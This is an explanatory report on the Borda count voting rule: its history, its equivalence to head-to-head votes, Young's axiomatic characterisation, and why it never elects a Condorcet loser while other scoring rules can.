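# The Borda count: how it scores candidates, what it guarantees, and how well it identifies a losing candidate

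## How does the Borda count turn rankings into a result?

The Borda count is a voting rule for elections with more than two candidates. Each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst. With m candidates, a first place is worth m − 1 points, and each lower place is worth one point less, down to zero for last place. The candidate with the most points wins, and the totals also rank the other candidates. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French mathematician and military engineer who proposed it to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris. It is a standard topic in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls Borda and his colleague the Marquis de Condorcet the two founding fathers of voting theory.

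People usually judge a voting rule by its winner, but we can also ask what to conclude about a candidate from a low Borda score, especially the lowest. Borda's own argument for the method started with an election in which the ordinary way of voting elected a candidate whom most voters ranked last.

Borda was not the first to think of the rule. Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and mathematician, proposed it in his *De concordantia catholica* in 1433–34 as a way for the seven prince electors to choose a Holy Roman emperor. With ten candidates, each elector would give 1 to the least suitable and so on up to 10 for the best, and the highest total would win. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, calls this exactly the Borda count, and Hägele and Pukelsheim (2004), in *Die Wahlsysteme des Nicolaus Cusanus*, know of no earlier source that adds up rank numbers. The electors never adopted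 it. It is less certain when Borda first proposed the rule. His memoir came out in 1784, in the Academy's volume for 1781, with a footnote in which he says that he had presented the ideas on 16 June 1770. McLean accepts that he gave the 1770 talk and reports that the minutes record no discussion of it. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, writes that no historian has found a 1770 memoir or any archival trace of one. The archives do show that Borda read a paper on elections on 21 July 1784, a week after Condorcet announced a book on the mathematics of voting. Condorcet, who ran the Academy's publications as permanent secretary, then added Borda's paper to the 1781 volume, which was already at the press. The 1770 date therefore rests largely on Borda's word, though Brian finds it realistic that he raised the matter then.

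### Points for places

A ballot here is one voter's ranking of all the candidates, without ties. A profile is the collection of all ballots in an election. A positional scoring rule assigns a fixed number of points to each ballot position and ranks candidates by their total points across the profile. The list of points, from first place to last, is the rule's score vector.

Plurality rule, which counts only first places, has the score vector (1, 0, ..., 0). With m candidates, the Borda count has the vector (m − 1, m − 2, ..., 1, 0), so the candidate in place k gets m − k points, as Shah and Micha write in their lecture slides. A candidate's total is its Borda score. The Eurovision Song Contest also uses a positional scoring rule. McLean describes it as Borda voting, but it is not strictly a Borda count, because each country gives its ten favourite songs 12, 10, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points,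 and the gaps between the top three are two points instead of one.

Many authors prefer a common scale for all these rules. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, give a first place 1 point and a last place 0, and require only that the points never rise on the way down the ballot. With three candidates, the only choice left is s, the number of points for second place, so the score vector is (1, s, 0). Plurality rule sets s = 0, and the Borda count sets s = ½.

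The score vectors (1, ½, 0) and (2, 1, 0) define the same rule, because multiplying every score by a positive number g and then adding a constant d doesn't change the order of the candidates. With n voters, each candidate appears exactly once on each of the n ballots, so a total of T becomes gT + dn. The dn is the same for every candidate, so the gap between any two totals is multiplied by g and keeps its sign. The converse also holds, so two score vectors induce the same rule exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Zwicker gives this full result as an exercise in a set of lecture slides.

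Borda wrote the value of a last place as *a*, the place above it as *a* + *b*, and the next as *a* + 2*b*, and remarked that *a* and *b* could be anything one liked. In his own calculations he set both to 1, which gives 3, 2 and 1 points when there are three candidates.

The argument requires every candidate to be on every ballot, and Cusanus's rules broke this condition. He worried that electors who were candidates would vote for themselves, so he told the organisers to withhold from each of them the slip with his own name on it. Hägele and Pukelsheim, in a chapter of Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto's *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (2008), work out what could follow. Suppose all seven electors agree that one of them is the best of the ten candidates, and also agree on the second best. The best man gets 10 points from each of his six colleagues, for a total of 60. The second-best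 man gets 9 from each of the seven electors, for a total of 63, and becomes emperor although every elector thinks the other man is better. Subtracting 5 from every score, so that places are worth 5 down to −4, changes the winner, because the totals become 30 for the best man and 28 for the second best.

### Borda's election of 1784

The example in Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, has 21 voters and three candidates.

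| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Under plurality rule A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C. The Borda count reverses the order completely:

| Candidate | First places | Second places | Third places | Borda score (2, 1, 0) | Borda's own scale (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 13 | 16 | 37 |
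| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 42 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 1 | 26 | 47 |

Each total on the 3-2-1 scale is the Borda score plus 21, one extra point per ballot, as the rule about constants predicts.

A won the ordinary vote with eight of the 21 votes because the 13 voters who ranked A last split seven to six between B and C. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either. He blamed the ballot. A voter who names only B shows that they prefer B to the others, but not how they rank A and C, and Borda thought those lower places had as much claim to count as the first.

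Published versions of this example differ. Barnett's translation in *The French Connection* (2020) contains two errors in the working. It gives 6 points instead of 18 for C's six first places at 3 points each, and 8 instead of 13 for A's thirteen third places at 1 point each. The totals of 37, 42 and 47 are correct. Other sources print a different profile. The summary that the Academy published alongside the memoir, probably written by Condorcet, has all eight of A's supporters ranking C second, while Doi and Nakamura have all eight ranking B second.

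| Version | Second choice of A's eight supporters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda's memoir | B for one, C for seven | 16 | 21 | 26 |
| The Academy's summary | C for all eight | 16 | 20 | 27 |
| Doi and Nakamura | B for all eight | 16 | 28 | 19 |

The plurality result is 8, 7, 6 in all three versions, but the Borda count elects C in the first two and B in the third. If k of A's eight supporters rank B second, B scores 20 + k and C scores 27 − k, so B overtakes C once k reaches 4. First places alone therefore cannot settle which of the two the voters prefer. A always finishes last, because its eight first places and thirteen last places give it 16 points, and neither rival can score below 19 however A's supporters split their second places.

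Different patterns of support can produce the same Borda score. B's 21 points come from seven first places, seven second places and seven third places, but a candidate whom all 21 voters put second would also score 21. A score of 0, however, always means last place on every ballot, and the maximum score, n(m − 1), always means first place on every ballot.

### Points are head-to-head votes

Another way to reach the same totals is through head-to-head contests, which compare two candidates by how many voters rank each above the other. These contests need no extra votes, since a complete ranking already shows which candidate the voter prefers in every pair. Nearly everything later in this report about losing candidates depends on this method.

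Look at a single ballot. The candidate in place k has m − k candidates below it, and a place k is worth m − k points. So the points that a ballot gives a candidate are simply the number of rivals the voter ranks below that candidate. Add this up over all the ballots and, instead of going voter by voter, collect the terms rival by rival. Writing N(x, y) for the number of voters who rank x above y,

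Borda score of x = the sum of N(x, y) over all rivals y.

A candidate's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives in all its head-to-head contests. In Borda's election, A loses to both B and C by 8 to 13, and B loses to C by 8 to 13. A therefore scores 8 + 8 = 16, B scores 13 + 8 = 21, and C scores 13 + 13 = 26, the same figures as before.

Borda proved this himself, and McLean calls the result Borda's equivalence theorem. His proof uses three candidates scored on the 3-2-1 scale. Let A have y first places, x second places and z third places among E voters. Its total is 3y + 2x + z. Since y + x + z = E, this equals 2y + x + E, and E is the same for every candidate, so the candidates can be compared on 2y + x alone. Each first place gives A two head-to-head votes, one against each rival, each second place gives it one, and a third place gives it none, so A's head-to-head votes also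 total 2y + x. He then asserted, correctly, that the same holds for any number of candidates.

Borda recommended collecting one ranking from each voter because he thought it far quicker than running the contests one at a time. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 contests, or 45 for Cusanus's ten candidates for emperor. Barnett suggests that Borda described the contests to reduce resistance to the ranking method, because nobody disputes how to decide an election between two candidates.

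A candidate's Borda score is the total number of votes they receive across all one-on-one contests, regardless of how many contests they win. The Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull described a voting method in 1299 that, according to McLean, can be read either as adding up votes, which is the Borda count, or as adding up victories, which is a different rule. In Borda's example, C wins two contests, B one and A none, so both methods give the same order, but in other elections they can differ. Under the Borda count, a heavy defeat lowers a candidate's score more than a narrow one, and a huge margin over a weak candidate can make up for a loss to a strong one. This is why, as Condorcet complained, the method can pass over a candidate who would beat every other one-on-one.

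The identity also supplies a yardstick. Every ballot contributes 0 + 1 + ... + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 points in all, so n ballots contribute n·m(m − 1)/2. Divide by the m candidates and the average Borda score is

n(m − 1)/2.

The average score is fixed before anyone votes, and it equals the score of a candidate who takes exactly half the votes, n/2, in each of its m − 1 contests. With 21 voters and three candidates, the average is 21. B scores exactly 21 because it got 2½ votes more than half against A and 2½ fewer than half against C. C scores 5 above the average and A scores 5 below.

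A candidate with a below-average Borda score received fewer than half of the votes across all their head-to-head contests combined. They may still have won some or even most of those contests by small margins. A candidate who loses every contest gets fewer than half of the votes each time, so they must score below average and can never win a Borda count.

### Winners, losers and cycles

The Borda winner is the candidate with the highest Borda score, and the Borda loser is the candidate with the lowest. In head-to-head contests, a Condorcet winner beats every other candidate and a Condorcet loser loses to every other candidate. A majority loser is a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank last.

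In Borda's election, C is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner, beating A and B by 13 to 8 each. Barnett points out that Borda did not comment on this. A is the Borda loser, the Condorcet loser and, with 13 last places out of 21, a majority loser. Borda cared mainly about A's defeats. He opened the memoir with them, before introducing points, and took it as evident that the electors wished to exclude such a candidate.

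A majority loser is always a Condorcet loser, because everyone who ranks a candidate last prefers each of its rivals to it. A Condorcet loser need not be a majority loser, and sometimes few voters rank it last. Doi and Nakamura use a family of profiles whose smallest interesting case has five voters: two rank the candidates Y, X, Z, two rank them Z, X, Y, and one ranks them Y, Z, X. X loses to both Y and Z by 2 to 3, so it is the Condorcet loser, yet only one voter ranks it last and the other four rank it second. The Borda scores are Y 6, Z 5 and X 4, against an average of 5. Calling X the loser here means that it narrowly loses to each rival, which is a much milder verdict than the one on A in 1784.

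There may also be no Condorcet winner or loser. McLean gives the smallest example, in which three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet discovered this. Every candidate wins one contest and loses one, and each scores 3 points, which is the average, so the result is a three-way tie under the Borda count.

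That tie comes from the symmetry of the example. If two voters hold the first ranking, two hold the second and one holds the third, the cycle remains: A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. But the Borda scores are now 6 for B, 5 for A and 4 for C. Because totals can always be put in order, the Borda count finds a loser even when the head-to-head contests produce none. In this election the loser is C, whom three of the five voters prefer to A.

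## Why should the points fall in equal steps?

C comes last in that five-voter election whenever a second place is worth less than a first. With the score vector (1, s, 0), A has 2 + s points, B has 2 + 2s and C has 1 + 2s, so C ties with A only at s = 1. Borda's election of 1784 is far more sensitive to s. There A has 8 points, B has 7 + 7s and C has 6 + 14s, and all three tie on 8 at s = 1/7. Below 1/7 the order is A, B, C, the same as under plurality rule. Above 1/7 it is C, B, A. Borda set s at ½, which puts A last instead of first, so the choice needs a defence.

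### What other score vectors reward

Plurality rule counts only first places. Antiplurality has the vector (1, ..., 1, 0), so each ballot in effect takes a point from the candidate it ranks last, and the candidate with the fewest last places wins. The Dowdall vector, which Nauru uses to elect its parliament, runs 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The drop from place k to place k + 1 is 1/(k(k + 1)), so the steps shrink fast, from ½ to 1/6 to 1/12. The baseball writers who choose the most valuable player in each American major league rank ten players, giving them 14, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and 0 to anyone left out. With eleven players in contention, this would be a Borda count (10 points down to 0) with a bonus of four points for every first place.

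A small test separates these rules. Suppose that two voters put one candidate first and third, and put another candidate second both times.

| Rule | Points | A first and a third place | Two second places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, ... | 1 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 1, ½, ⅓, ... | 1⅓ | 1 |
| Baseball | 14, 9, 8, ..., 1 | 22 | 18 |
| Borda, ten candidates | 9, 8, 7, ..., 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Antiplurality, ten candidates | 1, 1, ..., 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |

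Plurality, Dowdall and baseball scoring all favour the candidate with a first and a third over the candidate with two seconds. Antiplurality gives a tie here only because third place among ten candidates is not last. With three candidates, third is last, and the two seconds win by 2 to 1. Under the Borda count the two records tie, and the same holds anywhere on the ballot, because moving up one place always adds as many points as moving down one place removes.

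The choice of vector also determines what a low score means. The candidate with the lowest plurality score has the fewest first places, as C did in 1784 despite beating both rivals head-to-head. The lowest antiplurality score goes to the candidate with the most last places. The score counts head-to-head votes only when the steps are equal, because each extra rival ranked below a candidate then adds the same number of points.

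### Borda's reason and Condorcet's doubt

Borda considered a single ballot on which a voter ranks A above B and B above C. The ballot doesn't show where B's merit lies between A's and C's, so there is no reason to think that the voter put B nearer to A than to C. Borda concluded that the two gaps must count as equal. He added a second premise, that all voters are equal, so a given place must be worth the same on every ballot. For four candidates, he wrote only that the same reasoning proves the three gaps equal.

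Condorcet wasn't convinced that the spacing was settled. His 1785 book described the method of "a celebrated Geometer" more loosely than Borda had. A first place is worth one, a second place something less, and a third place less again. He granted that "setting the law of decreases for these values" could avoid many of the failures of the ordinary vote, but not all. Barnett reads this as aimed at the weakness in Borda's presentation. The 1784 election supports the first part of Condorcet's remark, since any value above 1/7 for second place, not just ½, keeps A from winning.

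The American political scientist Alfred de Grazia raised a sharper objection in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (1953). He accepted that nobody has grounds to say the voter placed B nearer to A, but objected that this doesn't show the two gaps are equal, as Borda went on to assume. The objection is fair, but it isn't a reason to prefer any other scoring vector. Plurality rule assumes that the gap between second and last place is zero, which is a much stronger assumption about voters' views, and de Grazia conceded that it shares the fault. He suggested collecting evidence on how strongly voters feel and deriving the weights from that.

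He also complained that a first place is worth less relative to a second as more candidates stand. On Borda's scale the ratio is 3 to 2 with three candidates and 4 to 3 with four. The ratio itself means little, since adding a constant to every score changes it without changing any result. But a voter's preference for their first choice over their second does count for less of the ballot's full range as the list grows. The step between the two is half of the distance from first to last with three candidates, and a ninth of it with ten.

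### Laplace's urn

Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to derive the spacing instead of assuming it. His mathematical theory of elections first appeared in the second edition of his *Théorie analytique des probabilités*, according to *Borda, Condorcet and Laplace* (McLean, McMillan and Monroe, 1998), and his *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* gives a version in words. He imagined each voter drawing balls from an urn with an endless supply and giving each candidate a number of balls in proportion to that candidate's merit. The assembly prefers the candidate with the most balls over all voters. A ranked ballot preserves only the order of these numbers, so Laplace treated every set of numbers that fits the order as equally possible and gave each candidate the average over all of them. These averages are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on up from last place, which is Borda's scale.

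In modern terms, suppose that a voter's estimates of the m candidates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every value in the range is equally likely. Then the k-th lowest estimate is, on average, k/(m + 1). Joining the ends of the line from 0 to 1 makes a circle. The m estimates and the join are m + 1 random points, which cut the circle into m + 1 arcs. By symmetry every arc has the same average length, 1/(m + 1), and the k-th lowest estimate lies k arcs from the join. With three candidates the averages are ¼, ½ and ¾.

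The result gives the Borda score a second meaning, besides the count of head-to-head votes. If n voters rank the m candidates, a candidate's expected total merit is

(Borda score + n)/(m + 1).

In the 1784 example, the expected totals are 9.25 for A, 10.5 for B and 11.75 for C. The average per voter is 0.44 for A and 0.56 for C. The Borda loser is the candidate with the lowest expected total, which here is A, though A's deficit looks modest given that 13 of the 21 voters ranked A last.

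This argument depends on the estimates being uniformly distributed as well as independent. If they are independent but follow an exponential distribution, in which modest merit is common and great merit rare, the average gap between first and second place is twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. With three candidates, the scoring vector becomes (1, ⅓, 0).

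Laplace derived these same unequal gaps for a different problem, in which an assembly chooses among contradictory propositions, only one of which can be true. The balls a voter assigns to each proposition then represent its probability, so the probabilities must sum to 1. With three propositions, averaging over all the divisions that fit the voter's ranking gives 11/18 to the first, 5/18 to the second and 1/9 to the last, which rescales to (1, ⅓, 0). For elections among candidates, he used the same method but recommended equal steps.

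For three candidates, any distribution of merit that is symmetrical about its middle also produces equal steps, because the middle candidate's average merit is at the centre. With four candidates, symmetry does not guarantee equal steps. If merit follows a bell curve, the average gaps are 0.73, 0.59 and 0.73 standard deviations, so the steps at the top and bottom of the ballot are larger than the middle one. Borda used the same reasoning but did not address this case.

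The economist Eric Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), assumes nothing about the distribution except that the candidates are interchangeable beforehand. He proves that the expected gap between two candidates is larger when a third is ranked between them than when none is, and adds that nothing further about the size of the gaps follows. His result gives some support to points that rise with every place, but equal steps need an extra assumption. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Procaccia, Sheffet and colleagues pursue Laplace's question more generally, asking which rule maximises expected welfare when voters have hidden utilities and report only rankings. Scoring rules play an important part in their answer.

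### Young's four conditions

In 1974 the mathematician H. Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only voting rule with four properties, or axioms, that he thought such a rule should have. He made no claim about merit. A rule here takes any profile, with any number of voters, and returns the winner or the tied winners.

Neutrality requires that the candidates' names make no difference. If every voter in the 1784 example had swapped A and C on the ballot, A would have won with 26 points and C would have finished last with 16. A rule that settles ties in favour of the sitting member is not neutral.

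Consistency requires that if some candidates win in each of two separate groups of voters, exactly those candidates win when the groups pool their ballots. For example, if A wins alone in one of a town's two wards and ties with B for first place in the other, A must win alone in the town as a whole. The Borda count satisfies this because it adds each candidate's points from the two wards, so A keeps the lead over B from the first ward.

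Faithfulness requires that if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins. The condition is needed because two absurd rules satisfy the other three. One declares a tie among all candidates in every election, and the other elects the Borda loser.

Cancellation requires all candidates to tie if every head-to-head contest is a draw. The smallest case with three candidates has two voters, one with the ballot A, B, C and the other with C, B, A, so each pair of candidates splits the votes evenly. Plurality rule violates cancellation here because it gives A and C one point each and B none.

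Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets all four conditions, for any number of candidates. Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, recount how the result developed. Hansson and Sahlquist gave a proof without linear algebra in 1976. Young published a broader theorem in 1975, and John Smith had independently found a version for full rankings in 1973. Under the 1975 theorem, any consistent rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must be a scoring rule. (It may break ties with a second scoring rule, unless a further condition rules this out.) Within that family, cancellation picks out the Borda count.

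Three candidates are enough to show how. Let the places be worth w₁, w₂ and w₃, and take the ballots A, B, C and C, B, A. A and C each collect w₁ + w₃, while B collects 2w₂. Cancellation demands a tie, so

w₂ = (w₁ + w₃)/2.

The middle place is worth the average of the other two. Faithfulness then requires w₁ to be larger than w₃, so the rule is the Borda count.

With four candidates, a ballot and its reverse no longer suffice, for the reason that the bell curve has already shown: they force the two ends of the ballot to match and leave the middle step free. Four ballots do the job:

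- C, A, B, D
- D, A, B, C
- B, A, C, D
- D, C, B, A

Each of the six contests is a draw, two votes to two. Set a first place at 3 points and a last place at 0. D has two first places and two last places, for a total of 6. A has three second places and a last, so three second places must also be worth 6, and a second place is worth 2. B has one first place and three thirds, so 3 + 3w₃ = 6, and a third place is worth 1. Other vectors produce a winner and a loser from the same four ballots:

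| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dowdall | 1¾ | 2 | 2 1/12 | 2½ |
| Antiplurality | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Borda | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

D wins under plurality and Dowdall and comes last under antiplurality. A comes last under plurality and Dowdall even though it draws with every rival, so these two rules can give the lowest score to a candidate who has lost to nobody. The Borda count cannot, because a candidate who draws with every rival has exactly the average score, and the lowest score is below the average unless all candidates tie.

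Young's theorem concerns winners. Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, proved the version for complete rankings, which is more relevant to identifying who comes last. They keep neutrality and cancellation but apply consistency to pairs, which requires that if two groups each rank A at least as high as B, the combined electorate must too, and must rank A strictly higher if either group did. They replace faithfulness with monotonicity, which requires that if A is at least level with B and one voter then moves A above some third candidate, A must finish strictly ahead of B.

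Their voters need not hold a consistent ranking. Each voter picks a winner in every pair, and may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The theorem therefore also covers a sports league in which every team plays every other once per round. Ranking the teams by total wins is the only method that meets the four conditions. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, restate the theorem for ordinary ballots. They restore faithfulness in place of monotonicity, and it now requires that the result match a lone voter's whole ranking.

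### Which condition can a critic reject?

Cancellation by itself constrains only the few elections that are perfectly balanced, but combined with consistency it constrains all elections. Nitzan and Rubinstein show that under these two conditions the ranking can depend only on the head-to-head margins, meaning the difference in votes in each contest.

They first show that reversing every ballot must reverse the ranking. They then prove by contradiction that two profiles with the same margins always have the same ranking. Suppose two profiles have the same margins, but C finishes ahead of D only in the second. If every ballot in the first profile is reversed, C is at least level with D there. When these reversed ballots are pooled with the second profile, C must be ahead of D by consistency. But the pooled margins are all zero, so C and D must tie by cancellation, which is a contradiction.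 Young needed no separate condition that voters count equally because the ranking depends only on the margins, which don't record who cast which vote.

A critic can therefore object that cancellation already contains most of the conclusion. With the ballots A, B, C and C, B, A, one person may think that B should win as the compromise whom nobody ranks last, which amounts to setting s above ½. Another may prefer A or C because an office needs someone with committed support, which amounts to setting s below ½. Cancellation rules out both. The justification is Borda's argument, applied to the result instead of the ballot, that the rule must not separate the candidates when the rankings provide no reason to. Someone who thinks that first places deserve extra weight as such will not accept this, and can keep the Dowdall vector, which satisfies neutrality, consistency and faithfulness.

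Without consistency, the conditions also allow rules other than the Borda count. Nitzan and Rubinstein describe one that ranks candidates by their record of contests won and lost and uses Borda scores to break ties. It depends only on the margins, so it satisfies cancellation, and it fails only consistency. Maskin calls Young's consistency a very strong condition, and his own characterisation of the Borda count uses a much weaker one. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one cannot satisfy consistency.

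Kelly and Qi (2018), in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, consider two voters, one who ranks X directly above Y and one who ranks Y directly above X. If both swap the pair, the winners should stay the same. With a fixed number of voters, the Borda count is the only scoring rule that satisfies this condition. The baseball vector fails it because its steps are unequal. Suppose one writer moves X from first to second, below Y, and another moves X from tenth to ninth, above Y. X loses five points and gains only one, even though the two swaps are opposite.

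Barberà and Bossert (2021), in *Opinion Aggregation*, start from a collection of separate judgements that one alternative is better than another, with no record of who made them. Most scoring rules can't be applied to such data, because they require each alternative's place on each ballot. The Borda count still works if each alternative's score is its wins minus its losses. Their characterisation uses a stronger form of cancellation, in which a win for X over Y can offset a win for Y over a third alternative Z, provided that the loss of X's win and Z's defeat is also accounted for. They also require that the ranking respond to new judgements in the right direction and contain no cycles.

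They concede that relying on net wins may look debatable on the surface, but defend it as natural and unifying. Their theorem does not assume Borda's equal gaps, and they offer it as a justification for them after the fact. The defence is strongest when the data consist only of pairwise comparisons, such as match results or repeated choices between two products. In an election, officials have whole ballots, so a critic who wants to give first places extra weight has the information to do it.

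## Why can a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest never win?

Adding one voter to the four balanced ballots that single out the Borda count shows that plurality rule can elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. On the four ballots, D draws with every rival and wins under plurality with two first places. The fifth voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D. D now loses to each rival by 2 votes to 3 but still wins under plurality, with two first places against one for each rival. The Borda scores are 9 for A, 8 for B, 7 for C and 6 for D, so D comes last.

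### The guarantee

The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, whatever the number of voters or candidates. A Condorcet loser X gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its Borda score is below the candidates' average of n(m − 1)/2. Some rival must therefore score above the average, so X can neither win nor tie for first place.

Because votes are whole numbers, X must also finish a minimum distance below the average score. If n is odd, X gets at most (n − 1)/2 votes in each contest and finishes at least (m − 1)/2 points below the average. If n is even, the shortfall is at least m − 1 points. In the five-voter election, D scored 6 points against an average of 7½, which is the closest a Condorcet loser can get in an election of that size.

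*Positionalist Voting Functions* (Gärdenfors, 1973) uses a scale that makes the argument even shorter. Each ballot gives a candidate the number of rivals ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. These numbers add up to zero on every ballot, and a candidate's total is the sum of its head-to-head margins. A Condorcet loser has only negative margins, so its total is negative and some rival's must be positive. The argument still works when voters rank some candidates as tied, because a tie between two candidates adds nothing to either one's score. It does not cover every way of scoring ballots that leave candidates out. For example, Nurmi notes in *Assessing Borda's Rule and Its Modifications* that the modified Borda count can elect a Condorcet loser.

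By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in every contest, so it scores above the average and can never finish last. Unless all the candidates tie, the Borda winner has won at least one head-to-head contest and the Borda loser has lost at least one. A Condorcet winner need not finish first, however, and a Condorcet loser must score below average but need not finish last. When a rule fails to put a Condorcet loser last, theorists call this a weak Borda paradox.

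### Why every other scoring rule fails

A voting rule shows the strong Borda paradox when it elects the Condorcet loser, and the strict Borda paradox when its ranking reverses the head-to-head order. Plurality rule shows both in Borda's 1784 example, where it ranks the candidates A, B, C and the head-to-head contests rank them C, B, A. In the version where all eight of A's supporters put B second, the head-to-head order is B, C, A, so plurality rule shows only the strong paradox.

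With three candidates and the score vector (1, s, 0), any value of s other than ½ allows the strong paradox. These two elections show it for s = 0.6 and s = 0.4:

| s | Ballots | X | Y | Z | X's contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 voters Y, X, Z; 10 voters Z, X, Y; 1 voter Y, Z, X | 12 | 11 | 10.6 | Loses both, 10 to 11 |
| 0.4 | 10 voters X, Y, Z; 10 voters X, Z, Y; 11 voters Y, Z, X; 11 voters Z, Y, X | 20 | 19.4 | 19.4 | Loses both, 20 to 22 |

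In the first election, the twenty voters with the ballots Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y leave X tied head-to-head with both rivals. They all rank X second, and two second places at 0.6 points each are worth more than a first and a last. The last voter makes X lose both contests but doesn't close the gap in points. The same pattern works for any s above ½. With k voters in each of the two large groups, X scores 2ks, Y scores k + 1 and Z scores k + s, so X wins once k is greater than 1/(2s − 1). When s is below ½, a first place is worth too much compared with a second, so X can win with only first and last places. With groups of k, k, k + 1 and k + 1 voters, X wins once k is greater than (1 + s)/(1 − 2s).

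The method extends to any number of candidates because the Borda count is the only scoring rule that satisfies cancellation. For any other score vector, there is therefore a profile in which every contest is a draw but the totals differ. Take a candidate with the highest total. If it shares the lead, add copies of the profile with the other candidates' names shuffled in every possible way, so that it leads alone. Then repeat the resulting profile until no single ballot could overturn the lead, and add one voter who ranks the leader last. The leader now loses every contest by one vote but still wins the election.

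Theorists reached this result in stages. According to Diss and Tlidi (2016), in *Another perspective on Borda's paradox*, the French historian Pierre Daunou showed in 1803 that the Borda count cannot put a Condorcet winner last, which excludes the strict paradox. They credit Gärdenfors and John Smith, both in 1973, with proving that no other scoring rule has this property once there are enough voters. The credit to Smith is clearer, because the theorems Gärdenfors uses to single out the Borda count rest on other conditions, such as stability, which prevents a minimal change on one ballot from moving a candidate from behind an uninvolved rival to ahead of it. Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976), in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle*, then proved that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser.

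The results of 1973 and 1976 are mirror images. Reversing every ballot and replacing s by 1 − s changes a total of T to n − T, which reverses the ranking. When the ballots in the first election in the table are reversed, ten voters rank the candidates Z, X, Y, ten rank them Y, X, Z and one ranks them X, Z, Y. X now beats both rivals by 11 to 10. But with s = 0.4, X scores 9, against 10 for Y and 10.4 for Z, so X finishes last despite being the Condorcet winner.

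### How many voters does a failure need?

The uniqueness result assumes that the electorate can be as large as necessary. *The Borda rule and the pairwise-majority-loser revisited* (Okamoto and Sakai, 2019) shows that it does not hold for a fixed number of voters. For example, with three candidates and six voters, every scoring rule meets the criterion.

With three candidates and six voters, a Condorcet loser cannot win outright under any rule that gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for third, where s is between 0 and 1. It gets at most two votes in each contest, or four in all. A first place gives it two votes and a second place gives it one, so at best it has two first places, one first and two seconds, or four seconds. These are worth 2, 1 + 2s and 4s points, and none exceeds the average score of 2 + 2s. At most, the loser can share a three-way tie, under plurality (s =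 0) or antiplurality (s = 1). With seven voters, plurality can elect the Condorcet loser. If three voters have the ballot X, Z, Y, two have Y, Z, X and two have Z, Y, X, then X wins by 3 to 2 to 2 but loses both contests by 3 to 4.

Okamoto and Sakai also prove that every scoring rule other than the Borda count can elect a Condorcet loser in any electorate above some size, which depends on how far s is from ½. Suppose s is below ½ and n is odd. A Condorcet loser does best with (n − 1)/2 first places and no seconds, and this score exceeds the average score of n(1 + s)/3 only if n is greater than 3/(1 − 2s). With s = 0.49 the threshold is 150, so a committee of 101 members could use that value and never elect a Condorcet loser. With s = 0.499 the threshold is 1,500. A Condorcet loser wins just above that size in a profile that Doi and Nakamura use in their proofs, which has 751 voters with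 the ballot X, Z, Y, 750 with Y, Z, X and two with Z, Y, X. X loses both contests by 751 to 752 but wins the election by a thousandth of a point.

Some other rules also never elect a Condorcet loser if voters' rankings are restricted. *Scoring Rules and Preference Restrictions* (Kamwa and Valognes, 2017) considers three such restrictions for three candidates. In the best known, the candidates stand on a line from left to right and voters prefer those nearer to them, so nobody ranks the middle candidate last. Under that restriction, no rule with s of ½ or more can elect a Condorcet loser, but plurality still can. For example, suppose C is the centrist, and ten voters rank the candidates A, C, B, eight rank them B, C, A and three rank them C, B, A. A wins the plurality vote with 10 votes to B's 8 and C's 3, but loses to each rival head-to-head by 11 to 10.

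If instead there is a candidate whom nobody ranks first, the safe rules are those with s of ½ or less. If there is a candidate whom nobody ranks in the middle, only the Borda count (s = ½) is safe. An organiser who knew which pattern the ballots would follow could sometimes safely choose another rule, but only the Borda count is safe under all three patterns.

### How often does the strong paradox happen?

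Theorists estimate the frequency with two standard models of random ballots. In the first, impartial culture, each voter independently picks one of the m! possible rankings of m candidates, all equally likely. With three candidates, each ranking has a one in six chance. In the second, impartial anonymous culture, all anonymous profiles are equally likely. An anonymous profile records only how many voters hold each ranking, and there are 101,340,876 of them for three candidates and 101 voters.

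With two voters, the probability that both submit the same ranking is 1/6 under impartial culture. Under the anonymous model there are 21 equally likely records, six of which are unanimous, so the probability is 2/7. Voters are therefore more likely to agree under the anonymous model. In a large electorate under impartial culture, each ranking gets close to a sixth of the votes, so most contests are nearly tied.

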